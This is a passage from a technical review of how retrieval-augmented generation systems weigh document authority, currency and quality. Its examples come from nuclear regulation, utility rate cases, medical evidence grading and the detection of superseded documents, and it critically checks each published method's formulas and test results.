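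An IAEA Safety Guide plays much the same part as an NRC regulatory guide, but an IAEA Requirement does not have the legal force of an NRC regulation. IAEA standards bind the agency in its own operations and countries in projects it assists. Otherwise, they bind a plant only if its country has adopted them. An Ohio plant's own procedures may therefore matter more to it than an IAEA standard, even where the procedures say "should" and the standard says "shall."

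A verb such as "shall" helps find requirements within a document, but it does not show whether anyone has to follow the document. Dave and colleagues cite a count of about 1.1 million restrictions in the Code of Federal Regulations, based on words such as "shall", "must" and "required". Counting these words makes sense when every document is a regulation. In an industry standard, which may be voluntary, "shall" marks what a user has to do to claim compliance.

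### Document control

A plant also has to make sure its staff use the right copy of its own documents. The sixth of the 18 quality assurance criteria in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 covers the control of instructions, procedures and drawings for activities that affect quality. Authorised people must review and approve each document before its release. The licensee must make sure the document reaches the place where people do the work and that they use it there. The organisations that approved the original normally have to approve any changes.

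The proposed rule in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let some applicants use a streamlined alternative to Appendix B.

A search index makes a second copy of every document, and that copy is outside document control unless the licensee connects the two systems. Suppose a plant loads its procedures into an index on Monday and releases a new revision of one on Tuesday. A technician who then searches the index could receive an outdated torque value, correctly cited to the old revision. To prevent this, the document-control system could trigger an index update at every release, and each answer could show the revision number and link to the controlled copy, which the technician should still work from.

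### One temperature limit, several documents

After a loss-of-coolant accident, nuclear fuel keeps producing heat even though the reactor has shut down. If the zirconium cladding around the fuel gets hot enough, it reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle. If the cladding then shatters when cold water returns, the core could be left in a shape that water cannot cool.

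An engineer might ask several questions about the temperature of the cladding, and each has its answer in a different document.

| Question | Where to look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What limit must the plant meet? | Section 50.46 of the regulations | A calculated maximum of 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) |
| How certain must the calculation be? | Regulatory Guide 1.157 | A 95% probability of staying within the limit is acceptable |
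| Why is there a limit? | A technical review | To keep the core in a shape that water can cool |
| How close would this plant come? | The plant's safety analysis report and later letters to the NRC | 2,110 °F in one plant's 2007 report |
| What must operators do today? | The plant's technical specifications and procedures | Keep power, water levels and equipment within set limits |

The binding rule, as published in the eCFR, requires "a high level of probability" that the plant will stay within the limits but doesn't give a percentage. In Regulatory Guide 1.157, the NRC accepts 95% but doesn't require it. A licensee can instead use the more prescriptive method in the eCFR's Appendix K, which specifies, for example, how to treat swelling and rupture of the cladding. Appendix K is part of the regulations, so its required features bind any licensee that uses this method.

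The engineer needs a technical source to learn why the limit exists. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, explains that regulators originally used the limits on cladding temperature and oxidation as surrogates for keeping the core coolable, which is much harder to calculate directly.

Other technical documents are easier to misuse. In *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*, NRC staff examine a petition alleging that the 2,200 °F limit is too high to be conservative. Like the petition on ruptured fuel rods, the analysis could closely match a question about the limit, but it doesn't change the limit that a plant must meet.

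The plant's own figure is a calculated result, not a limit. In 2007, the safety analysis report for Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, gave a peak of 2,110 °F, which is 90 °F below the limit. Newer calculations may have replaced that number.

The latest figure may be in a letter to the NRC rather than in the report. Under section 50.46, a licensee must tell the NRC within 30 days when errors or changes in its calculations shift the peak temperature by a total of more than 50 °F, counting both increases and decreases as positive. If one correction adds 30 °F and another subtracts 25 °F, the total is 55 °F and the licensee must report it, although the calculated peak has risen by only 5 °F.

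The 2,200 °F limit applies to the peak temperature calculated for a hypothetical accident, so operators cannot check it by measurement. They instead keep the plant within the conditions that the calculation assumes, such as the amount of water in the emergency tanks. A retrieval system should therefore answer a control-room question about those tanks from the technical specifications, which set those conditions, even though the temperature limit is in a higher-ranking document.

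The limit was still current in the eCFR's version of July 17, 2026, which lists no amendment to the section since 2007. In the NRC's *Draft Final Rule* (2016), staff asked the commissioners to approve new cooling criteria, but the section does not contain them. The NRC finalised a change to Part 50 in October 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), but that rule concerns test data from government reactor projects, and applicants who use the data must still meet the NRC's requirements. Engineers should check the limit again once the NRC completes its wider rewrite of the reactor rules, expected in December 2026 according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*.

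### Why one ladder is not enough

A system that always put the highest-ranking document first would answer "What is the limit?" correctly but do worse on "Why 2,200 °F?", because the rule contains no explanation. If the system ranked by technical detail instead, a long study of cladding failure could rank above the short sentence that binds the plant.

A single ranking also fails when a document for one plant changes the effect of a general rule. Section 50.46 covers two types of zirconium alloy, zircaloy and ZIRLO, so licensees that wanted to use another alloy, such as M5, have had to ask the NRC for an exemption. An exemption overrides part of the regulation only for the plant it names. A licence condition can also be stricter than the general rule.

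Before ranking documents, a retrieval system needs to establish which plant the question concerns and whether the engineer wants a requirement, an accepted method, an explanation or a fact about the plant. For a requirement, it can start with the regulations and the plant's licence, including any exemptions. For an explanation, it can put technical reports first and show the rule beside them. If the answer depends on the plant and the engineer has not named one, the system should ask which plant it is.

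### Nuclear vocabulary without a record of authority

A search model can learn from nuclear texts that "LOCA" means a loss-of-coolant accident and that "cladding" means the casing of a fuel rod. This helps it find documents on the right subject, but those include petitions as well as regulations. To rank the regulations higher, the system needs a record of each document's type, issuer, status and plant, or at least a model trained to recognise them.

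Atomic Canyon, an American company, has put much of its effort into vocabulary. It used the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train its FERMI search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). FERMI is the search engine for NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the company launched for American plants in August 2026.

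NIVA has two parts. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions using regulatory guides, NUREG reports, Nuclear Energy Institute guidance, and material from two other industry bodies, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and EPRI. The Operating Experience Assistant finds reports of past events by meaning as well as wording. None of the sources the company lists for either assistant binds a plant by default.

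Atomic Canyon connects its tools to a plant's licensing basis and procedures through Neutron, the platform NIVA runs on. Without that connection, an engineer who asks what their own plant must do could get a good summary of general guidance that omits the licence condition that determines the answer.

Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, and other early users tested NIVA for six months. The launch report in World Nuclear News gives no accuracy figures and describes no ranking by legal force. FERMI may have learned some differences between rules and reports from its training on NRC documents, but the size of the training set is not evidence that it can identify which documents are binding.

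### A filter for the right case

Ontario Power Generation, which runs nuclear plants in Canada, has a search system with an explicit rule about which documents may count. The system covers price regulation, not reactor safety. The company has to justify its costs to the Ontario Energy Board in long applications called rate cases. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar et al., 2026) describes how the system's developers moved from a single search to a system that plans its own searches.

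The system labels each chunk with its rate case year and its exhibit, the numbered part of the application it came from. When a question arrives, a language model infers which years and exhibits are relevant. A hard filter then excludes all other chunks before the system ranks the rest by how well their wording and meaning match the question. Without this filter, de Costa and colleagues warn, a search across cases can produce "legally incoherent evidence mixtures". For instance, an answer might combine an old cost forecast with the revenue request in a newer case.

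The model begins with five chunks at a time. It reads a whole document only if the expected gain in evidence outweighs the extra time and cost:

ΔU > λ_T ΔT + λ_C ΔC

ΔU is the expected gain, ΔT the added delay and ΔC the added cost. The two λ values set how much delay and cost matter. If the evidence is still insufficient at the end, the system marks its answer as uncertain.

This filter selects documents by applicability, not authority, so within the right case it doesn't distinguish the company's testimony from an engineering study. If the model infers the wrong year, the filter would also exclude the exhibit that contains the answer.

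The published test is small. All six runs on energy board questions succeeded, and the logs record 67 chunk searches and 7 readings of whole documents. The median time across all 14 runs was 92 seconds. de Costa and colleagues did not compare the old and new versions on the same questions or report the accuracy of individual answers, so the benefit of the filter is unknown.

### Three tiers for one reactor

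Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, in *From Data to Evidence*, came closer to representing the nuclear order. They built a system, presented at the PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, to draft a safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. They sorted about 140 documents into three tiers:

- **Primary evidence:** the 2024 amendment to the safety analysis report, the licence conditions, the technical specifications and licence amendments.
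- **Supporting evidence:** safety analysis reports from 2003 and 2021, reports on the fuel, and operating procedures.
- **Guidance:** regulatory guides, industry standards and NUREG-1537, which sets out what a research reactor's report should contain.

A registry marks documents as active, superseded or reference. The system favours active documents and uses superseded ones only when the active ones lack enough evidence. It stores each chunk with its document's name, the page and section, the time the system loaded it, and a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes). A graph database links chunks to the regulations they cite and the reactor parts they describe.

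To order the chunks, the system combines their ranks from a search by meaning and a search by words:

score = 1 / (60 + r_m + 1) + 1.5 / (60 + r_w + 1)

Here r_m and r_w are a chunk's ranks in the two searches. If ranks start at 0, a passage of general guidance that comes first in both searches scores 0.041, and a passage about the actual reactor that comes third in both scores 0.040. The formula includes neither tier nor status, so the system has to apply its preference for active documents separately.

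That preference did not always prevent errors. The first draft described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. Another section left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium dioxide in polyethylene. In both cases, the search had returned general NRC guidance written for other types of reactor. The draft also gave two values for the reactor's power, one from before a licence amendment.

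The system compares each drafted sentence with the retrieved passages and flags any sentence without a close match. This check would probably not catch the enrichment error, since the wrong guidance was among the retrieved passages. Mandelli and colleagues fixed the fuel errors by rewriting the search instructions for those sections to specify the reactor's own fuel. In six other cases, the draft made unsupported claims about systems the reactor does not have, such as emergency core cooling, until the team marked those systems as not applicable.

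The system drafted 47 sections with a language model and inserted 201 markers where it lacked evidence. The team counted four critical factual errors. It redrafted nine sections and reported that no unsupported claims remained in them. The markers are valuable because a writer might otherwise cover a gap with fluent prose. But the trial involved one reactor and had no comparison without the tiers, so it cannot show how much the tiers helped.

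The tiers also mix different properties. Mandelli and colleagues say the registry marks the second tier "superseded", but a report on the fuel can still be correct after an amendment to the safety analysis report. No tier includes the regulations themselves, although the graph records references to them. In effect, the tiers rank documents by how closely they describe this reactor. That suits a system for describing the reactor, but an engineer asking what it must comply with would need a different order.

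### A railway system with little to rank

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system performs when its developers have largely settled the question of authority in advance. They built a question-answering tool for an Italian engineering company, using just three technical specifications for European train control, one of them 701 pages long. Users could search one specification or all three and see the passages behind each answer.

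Five testers rated answers from three versions of the tool on a scale of 1 to 4. The share of answers with the top rating rose from 23% to 39% and then 62%, while the share with the lowest fell from 44% to 30% and then 15%. The average rating for the last version was 3.21. The paper reports an average of 1.25 for the first version, but its percentages work out to about 2.2.

The second version added word matching to a search that had relied on meaning alone. The third stored tables separately from the surrounding text, with a caption and a short summary written by a person, and used a newer language model. Russo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the ratings which change helped most. The models were small enough to run on the company's own computers, and stronger ones might do better.

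Even with only three approved documents, about one answer in seven received the lowest rating. The testers mainly blamed the search step, which worked poorly when an answer depended on several passages far apart. They also asked for better handling of very long tables.

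## Combining relevance with source quality in one ranking

Once each document has a quality label, a developer must decide how much weight to give the label relative to relevance. This section covers soft weights, which some developers choose by hand and others learn from examples. In published tests, both kinds changed which documents ranked first, but there is much less evidence that they improve answers.

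### Multiplying by a fixed prior

The simplest rule multiplies a document's relevance score by a source prior, with one fixed number for each type of source:

score = similarity × prior

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose these priors for health documents, using their own judgement rather than data:

| Source type | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
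| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with a blood pressure drug. A peer-reviewed paper has a similarity of 0.50 to the question and a source-quality weight of 0.95, while a blog post has a similarity of 0.90 and a weight of 0.50. Multiplying similarity by weight gives the paper 0.475 and the blog post 0.45, so the paper ranks first although the blog post matches the question far better.

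That is the right result if both sources answer the question and differ mainly in wording. Papers use technical terms that patients don't, which can lower their similarity to a question in everyday language. The same result is harmful if the paper scored 0.50 because it doesn't contain the answer. A study of how the painkiller works in rats could then displace a pharmacist's blog post about the exact combination.

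With these priors, a blog must also be 1.9 times as similar to the query as a peer-reviewed paper to outrank it. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so no blog can outrank a paper with a similarity above 0.53, and for such papers the soft weight works like a hard filter against blogs.

These priors would not suit nuclear engineering. An NRC regulation would get 0.90 as a government document, less than a journal article about fuel cladding. An NRC notice denying a petition would also get 0.90, because the source type reflects who published a document, not whether it is legally binding.

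### A test on ten questions

In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's test on 120 health documents, the priors raised precision at 5 from 0.48 to 0.72. Across the ten questions, relevant documents filled 36 of the 50 top-five places, up from 24.

The share of misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14. The priors therefore improved topical relevance much more than safety, which is odd because a document's source type doesn't indicate its topic. Perhaps the reputable documents in this small collection happened to be on topic more often, which might not be true of another collection.

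Misleading documents became less common for four questions, stayed the same for four and became more common for two, one on cancer screening and one on treatment efficacy. A prior can move a misleading document up the ranking if harmless documents above it have even lower priors. For example, an accurate AI-generated summary with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.24, while a misleading user post with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.28.

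The researchers ran no significance test and call the results exploratory. The test setup also favoured their method, since every misleading document had a label with a low prior. When they gave misleading documents false labels with higher priors, the system was worse at keeping them out.

They tried narrower and wider gaps between the priors on four of the questions. With a gap of 0.25 between the highest and lowest prior, precision at 5 was 0.55, barely above the 0.50 for similarity alone. With a gap of either 0.65 or 0.89, it was 0.80. This suggests that the gap has to be fairly large but its exact size matters less, although the difference between 0.55 and 0.80 is only five documents.

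One optional step lets a document borrow credibility from its three nearest neighbours in meaning:

new prior = prior + 0.10 × Σ (similarity to neighbour × neighbour's prior)

This step could reward misleading user posts that closely resemble peer-reviewed papers. Such a post starts with a prior of 0.40, which rises to 0.63 if its neighbours are three peer-reviewed papers, each with a similarity of 0.8 to it. A genuine paper can gain very little, because the system caps priors at 1. The researchers report that the step made only a marginal difference in their collection.

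### Hand-set weights for study designs

Medical systems can use evidence levels instead of source types. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R2*, describe one such system, which shares some of its developers with Med-R3. It first ranks documents by relevance and keeps the top ones. Relevance then drops out, and a new score decides the order:

score = level × type × (1 + usefulness)

- **Level** runs from 9 points for the best evidence to 1 for the weakest. Every guideline gets 7.
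- **Type** is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the document is the kind the question calls for. A question about how to carry out a procedure, for example, calls for a description of steps.
- **Usefulness** measures how much the document helps a small language model predict a reference answer. It is 0 if the document doesn't help.

Lu and colleagues chose multiplication partly so that no single factor would dominate, but the evidence level still can, because it varies ninefold. A systematic review that is probably the wrong type (0.2) and doesn't help the model at all scores 9 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. It outranks an expert's article of the right type (0.9) with a usefulness of 0.8, which scores 1 × 0.9 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.62.

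Evenly spaced points also have uneven effects when a system multiplies them. Moving from the second-highest level of evidence to the highest raises a score by 12.5%, while moving from the lowest level to the next one up doubles it.

The usefulness measure relies on a reference answer from a larger language model because the true answer isn't known in advance. A document that contradicts the reference answer gets no credit for usefulness, even if the document is right. For example, if the reference answer followed the old cohort studies of hormone therapy, the trial that contradicted them would get no credit for usefulness.

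Adding this reranker to a plain RAG system raised the average accuracy of all four models tested on five medical exams by 1 to 8 points. LLaMA3.1-8B gained the most, from 48.4% to 56.3%. Lu and colleagues did not test the evidence level separately from the other two factors, so its share of the gain is unknown. Some of the gain may come from the larger model, which they had trained on practice questions for three of the five exams. LLaMA3.1-8B improved by an average of 12 points on those three exams and less than 2 on the others, but Qwen2.5-14B didn't show this pattern.

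### Reliability, disagreement and fit to the patient

*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on meta-analysis. The system retrieves 15 papers from PubMed for each multiple-choice question and assesses them in three steps.

The first is reliability. A paper gets 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for a recent date. A language model then adjusts the score after checking matters such as randomisation, blinding and missing data.

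The second is heterogeneity, or disagreement between studies. For each possible answer, a language model marks every paper as supporting it (1), opposing it (0) or irrelevant. The system calculates how much disagreement would remain if it left out each paper in turn. It drops a paper that causes too much disagreement, unless the paper's reliability is above a set threshold.

Meta-analysts usually give precise studies more weight, but many papers don't report the standard errors this requires. Sun and colleagues therefore assume the same error variance, v, for every paper. Their measure of disagreement then reduces to:

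τ² = s² − v

s² is the sample variance of the 1s and 0s, and τ² cannot go below 0. Suppose four papers support an answer, one opposes it, and v is 0.1. Then s² is 0.2 and τ² is 0.1. Removing the opposing paper lowers τ² to 0, while removing one of the supporting papers raises it to 0.15. The system would therefore target the opposing paper for removal, whether it was a small pilot study or a trial of 16,608 women. Only a high reliability score could prevent this, although the published procedure also keeps any paper that passes for at least one of the possible answers.

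When studies conflict, GRADE reviewers would lower their certainty. META-RAG instead removes some of the conflicting evidence, so what the language model receives may be more consistent than the literature.

The third step is fit to the patient. A language model compares the patients, treatments and outcomes in each paper with those in the question, and the system combines these scores into one number, T. The final score is:

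score = r² × T

Squaring the reliability score, r, makes it count heavily. A paper with a reliability of 4 has to fit the patient four times as well as a paper with a reliability of 8 to rank equally.

Sun and colleagues report that META-RAG gains up to 11.4 percentage points over a random choice among the retrieved papers. That figure comes from a small Llama model, which scored 38.7% with no papers and 44.0% with META-RAG, a gain of 5.3 points. In a larger test with 5,000 questions, Qwen2.5-32B's score fell from 62.1% with no papers to 60.3% with randomly chosen ones, but rose to 64.3% with META-RAG.

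The researchers also removed one step at a time, using the small Llama model. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without reliability, to 38.7% without the check for disagreement, and to 34.7% without fit to the patient. This test used at most 300 questions, so chance could explain the gaps between the steps. Still, the results are a reason to check whether evidence applies to the patient instead of only grading it.

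### Learning the weights from examples

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, tried to avoid hand-set weights. They built SR-RAG, a question-answering system for sports rehabilitation, and gave it a reranking method called Bayesian Evidence Tier Reranking (BETR). Each passage gets the score:

r = a·s + u(grade)

Here s is the relevance score from a reranker, a is a learned scale, and u is a learned adjustment for the document's grade. The top grade has an adjustment of 0, and the others have penalties. Training produced a scale of 1.035 and these adjustments:

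| Grade | Documents | Adjustment (u) | Relevance lead needed to beat grade A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guidelines and expert consensus | 0 | – |
| B | Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | −0.129 | 0.12 |
| C | Randomised trials | −0.258 | 0.25 |
| D | Cohort studies | −0.386 | 0.37 |
| E | Other research | −0.515 | 0.50 |

Suppose a guideline passage has a relevance score of 1.0. Its final score is 1.035 × 1.0 = 1.035. A passage from a randomised trial with a relevance score of 1.2 gets 1.035 × 1.2 − 0.258 = 0.984, so the guideline ranks higher because of its better grade. If the trial's relevance score is 2.0, its final score is 1.812, and it ranks higher because its greater relevance outweighs its lower grade.

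Even the lowest grade reduces a passage's ranking score only as much as losing half a point of relevance would. This reranker's relevance scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and a good match can score several points higher than a poor one. The grade therefore mostly affects the order of passages with similar relevance scores. In one example, a physician asks when children with congenital heart disease should do high-intensity interval training, and BETR moves a guideline passage above a trial that matches the question slightly better.

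### How BETR learns

The training data are 983 questions, each with a set of passages that support the reference answer. BETR pairs each supporting passage with up to 20 other passages that the search returned for the same question. It then estimates the probability that the supporting passage will rank higher:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a(s₁ − s₂) + u₁ − u₂

The number 1 marks the supporting passage, and 2 marks the other one. Training adjusts a and the grade penalties to maximize these probabilities across all the pairs.

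If the trial is the supporting passage in the close comparison above and the guideline is not, z is 0.207 − 0.258 = −0.051, and P is 49%. To raise P, training would reduce the penalty on trials. If the guideline were the supporting passage instead, P would be 51%, and training would increase the penalty. The final penalties balance thousands of such adjustments.

BETR builds each grade's penalty by adding a non-negative step to the penalty of the grade above. It can therefore learn equal penalties for two grades, but never a smaller penalty for the lower one.

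BETR also subtracts a cost for large steps:

cost = (δ_B² + δ_C² + δ_D² + δ_E²) / 2τ²

Each δ is the step down to that grade, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the penalty pulls the steps towards zero. With no data, every step would be 0 and the system would rank almost entirely by relevance. The formula averages the evidence from the questions rather than summing it, so ten times as many questions would not weaken the pull towards zero, although Zhang and colleagues write that the data outweigh the penalty as they accumulate.

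The four learned steps are almost identical, at about 0.129 each. Real differences in usefulness between reviews, trials and cohort studies are unlikely to be so even, so the result may reflect the method more than the data. The published paper doesn't rule that out.

### How much the learned weights add

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of reranking the same passages for 327 new questions. One used relevance alone, one added a hand-designed penalty that grew by an equal step with each grade, and one used BETR. The supporting passage ranked higher in 52% of pairs with relevance alone, 59% with the equal-step penalty and 64% with BETR.

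BETR and the hand-designed method both use equal steps, so the hand-designed method would have produced the same ranking as BETR with a step of 0.124. Its lower score must come from the step size the researchers chose for it, not from any pattern that only BETR could learn. This weakens their conclusion that learning from data beats tuning by hand.

SR-RAG's complete answers were compared with those of five other systems, and then parts of SR-RAG were removed one at a time. The table shows the main results, all with DeepSeek-V3 writing the answers.

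| System | Supporting passages in the top ten | Key facts covered | Match to patient, treatment and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.582 |
| Med-R2, adapted | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.678 |
| SR-RAG | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.788 |
| SR-RAG without BETR | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.768 |
| SR-RAG without medical categories in its graph | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.701 |

SR-RAG did better than every other system, but BETR contributed little. Without BETR, two of these scores fell by less than 0.01 and the third fell by 0.02. Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for the 0.02 drop, so it could be noise. SR-RAG without BETR was still well ahead of Med-R2. Organising the collection by patient, treatment and outcome contributed much more than BETR did.

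SR-RAG also favours guidelines by searching them separately from all other documents and then merging the two lists, so other research cannot crowd them out before reranking. The researchers did not test the system without this separate search, which may matter more than BETR.

Five clinicians rated SR-RAG's answers to 20 questions on qualities such as accuracy and safety, and the average ratings ranged from 4.66 to 4.84 out of 5. They did not rate answers from a version without BETR, so their ratings do not show whether the learned weights improved the answers.

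*Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect on answers with a different kind of quality score. The study used facts that software had extracted from Chinese diabetes guidelines, each scored for how well it was formed and how well the text supported it. The system used these scores to rank the facts and to tell the language model which ones to rely on. The share of answers that left out required knowledge fell from 16.3% to 5.3%. These figures don't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the instructions to the model, and the scores mainly catch errors in extraction. All the facts came from guidelines, so the study doesn't show whether ranking guidelines above trials would help.

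### What the training takes for granted

BETR can learn how much the grades matter but not what order they should be in. Zhang and colleagues put guidelines and expert consensus at the top, while Zhao and colleagues, in their system for brain scans, put expert opinion and consensus in the lowest of five levels. If trials answered the training questions better than guidelines did, BETR could reduce the difference to zero but not reverse it. A guideline from the 1990s that relied on the cohort studies of hormones would get an A, and the later trial that contradicted those studies would get a C.

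The training labels may also favour some grades. GPT-4o wrote each question from a passage, and the researchers sampled the passages by grade. If guidelines make up a small part of the collection but supply a large share of the questions, guideline passages will be labelled correct disproportionately often. Training would then favour them because of how the researchers sampled the passages.

DeepSeek-V3 helped label which passages supported an answer. Guidelines tend to state their conclusions outright, which may make them easier to recognise as support. Two people relabelled the passages for 80 questions, and SR-RAG still outperformed the two other systems tested on them. This supports the overall comparison, but the labels were not meant to record whether a supporting passage was medically correct.

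The weights may not suit another specialty or another reranker. They come from 21 sports conditions, and the researchers did not test them elsewhere. Rare diseases may have few trials, so good answers would more often come from cohort studies and case reports. A different reranker might produce scores between 0 and 1, where a penalty of 0.5 would be decisive instead of slight.

In nuclear engineering, the right ranking depends on what the engineer is asking for, so a developer would have to learn separate weights for each kind of question.

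### Adding or multiplying

BETR adds its quality adjustment, whereas a fixed prior multiplies. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also add:

score = α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity

Trust and similarity both range from 0 to 1, and α sets their relative weights. The table shows the results of this rule and of simple multiplication for three invented documents.

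| Document | Similarity | Quality | Multiplied | Added, α = 0.6 | Added, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline, loosely on topic | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | **0.72** | 0.51 |
| Trial, clearly on topic | 0.60 | 0.7 | **0.42** | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Blog, very close match | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.54 | **0.72** |

Each method ranks a different document first from the same documents and labels. Multiplication favours documents that score reasonably well on both relevance and source quality, because a low score on either reduces the product. Addition allows a high score on one to make up for a low score on the other.

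Adding relevance and quality scores together is risky when quality has a large share of the total. *Research on Security Enhancement Methods* (2026), which describes a medical decision system, gives relevance a weight of 0.4 and authority and consistency weights of 0.3 each. A document with a relevance of 0.2 and full marks for authority and consistency scores 0.68. One with a relevance of 0.9 and half marks for both scores 0.66, so the almost irrelevant document ranks higher. Requiring a minimum relevance score would prevent this.

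Multiplying relevance by a source-quality prior only works when relevance scores are positive, and some rerankers give poor matches negative scores. If a peer-reviewed paper and an AI-generated post both have a relevance of −2, the priors above turn these into −1.9 and −0.6, and the AI-generated post ranks higher. A developer has to convert such scores to positive numbers first, or add the prior instead of multiplying.

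Li and Chen tested their rule on general-knowledge questions, half of which came with planted documents that gave false answers. They estimated trust from simulated user ratings and how well documents agreed with one another. On one set of questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reranking raised the share of factual documents in the top five from 54% to 87% and the share of correct answers from 28% to 41%. Also showing the model each document's trust score raised the share of correct answers to 46%.

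Accuracy was highest with α at 0.6 and changed little between 0.5 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it fell slightly as trusted but less relevant documents entered the top five. These values probably don't carry over to source priors, because the simulated ratings correctly marked 30% of the documents as true or false, and such ratings are much more informative than a label such as "blog" or "government".

Stronger models benefited from this help as much as weaker ones did. Averaged over three question sets, GPT-5 gained 23 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini gained 21. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that better models do not automatically detect false documents.

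### Why the pool of candidates matters

A scoring rule can only promote documents that the search step returned. If a system retrieves five documents and reranks only those, it can change their order but not precision at 5. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon therefore retrieved 15 documents and kept five. A government page ranked 16th by similarity would still be excluded, however high its prior.

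*Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) used 1,000 questions about patients' records, each with one target passage. Two searches supplied up to 30 candidates each, and a reranker reordered them by relevance. It put the target in the top ten for 606 questions and lower down for 172. For the other 222, the target was not among the candidates. A language model answered 63% of questions correctly when the target was in the top ten and 26% when it was not.

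A larger pool gives the quality weights more documents to rank, but more of them barely match the query. Under the fixed priors, a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.50 outranks a clinic's leaflet with a similarity of 0.65, because the leaflet counts as an organisation report, which has a lower weight. A pool of 15 might contain one such paper, while a pool of 500 might contain enough to fill the top five results. Developers should therefore choose the pool size and the strength of the weights together.

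Another option is to reserve places for each kind of source, as SR-RAG does for guidelines. *Traceable Cross-Source RAG for Chinese Tibetan Medicine Question Answering* (2026) describes a more flexible version for a system with several collections. Each collection gets a minimum number of candidates, and the system divides the remaining places according to how well each collection seems to match the question, plus a bonus for its authority. With three collections, 60 places and a minimum of ten each, 30 places would be left to divide, and an authoritative collection would usually get more of these than the others.

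## Finding the version in force and excluding withdrawn documents

Two editions of a guideline usually have the same publisher and document type, so a source prior gives them the same weight. To choose between them, a system needs a record of supersession, which is when a later document replaces or voids an earlier one. It can then lower the earlier document's rank with a soft weight or remove it with a hard filter.

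### Why a replaced document can match better

A document that voids another often shares few words with it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question on the library, the flaw and the lack of a fix. The release note for the corrected version reads like a product announcement and ranked 420th by similarity in a collection of 2,300 documents. A system would therefore probably answer from the warning and report that the flaw was still unpatched.

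Drug records show the same pattern. Labels describe diseases and treatments, while recall notices concern batches, contamination and sterility. Only 8.2% of the recall notices Bacellar collected contained any clinical term.

Successive editions of a guideline are so alike that the year in a question barely affects their retrieval scores. If a new edition drops its recommendation for a drug and no longer discusses it, a question about that drug will match the old edition best.

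### Following every replacement

Bacellar calls the task of finding the document that currently governs a question Controlling Authority Retrieval. It starts from an ordinary search and uses three ideas:

- **Supersession relation:** Document B supersedes document A if B is later, both concern the same thing (such as the same drug), and a rule states that documents of B's type replace documents of A's type.
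- **Closure:** The system takes the search results and adds every document that supersedes any of them, including replacements of replacements.
- **Frontier:** From this larger set, the system keeps only the documents that nothing has replaced.

If A is the set of search results, the target is front(cl(A)), the frontier of the closure of A. Suppose a search returns the 2015 edition of a guideline that had new editions in 2019 and 2024, each replacing the one before. The closure contains all three editions, and the frontier contains only the 2024 edition.

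Bacellar's measure, temporal compliance accuracy (TCA), is 1 if the answer is correct and no retrieved document has a replacement that the search did not also retrieve. Otherwise it is 0. Retrieving only the 2015 edition scores 0 even if its recommended dose is still current. Retrieving both the 2015 and 2024 editions can score 1, but the old edition could still mislead the language model, so Bacellar recommends removing it before the model writes an answer.

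### Why better matching cannot guarantee success

A search model that uses only the question and the text of each document may rank an old document above its replacement if the old one matches the question closely and the replacement hardly matches at all. Documents that resemble the old one but concern other drugs can also outscore the replacement, and each one that does pushes it down one place. Once five documents outscore the replacement, it is no longer in the top five, although the old document may still be first.

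Because the old document is the closest match to the question, a more accurate model would still retrieve it. To find the replacement reliably, the system has to search by something other than similarity to the question, such as the drug the document covers and its date.

This argument proves only that text matching will fail on some collections. If a new document names the one it replaces, matching words may be enough to find the new one.

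### Results on three collections

Bacellar tested a two-stage system in which an ordinary search finds the old document and an index then supplies the later document linked to it. The table shows the share of questions for which the later document was among the top five results.

| Collection | Questions | Word matching | Matching by meaning | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisories and fixes | 159 | 0.138 | 0.270 | 0.975 |
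| Overruled US Supreme Court cases | 122 | 0.893 | 0.172 | 0.926 |
| FDA drug labels and recalls | 500 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.774 |

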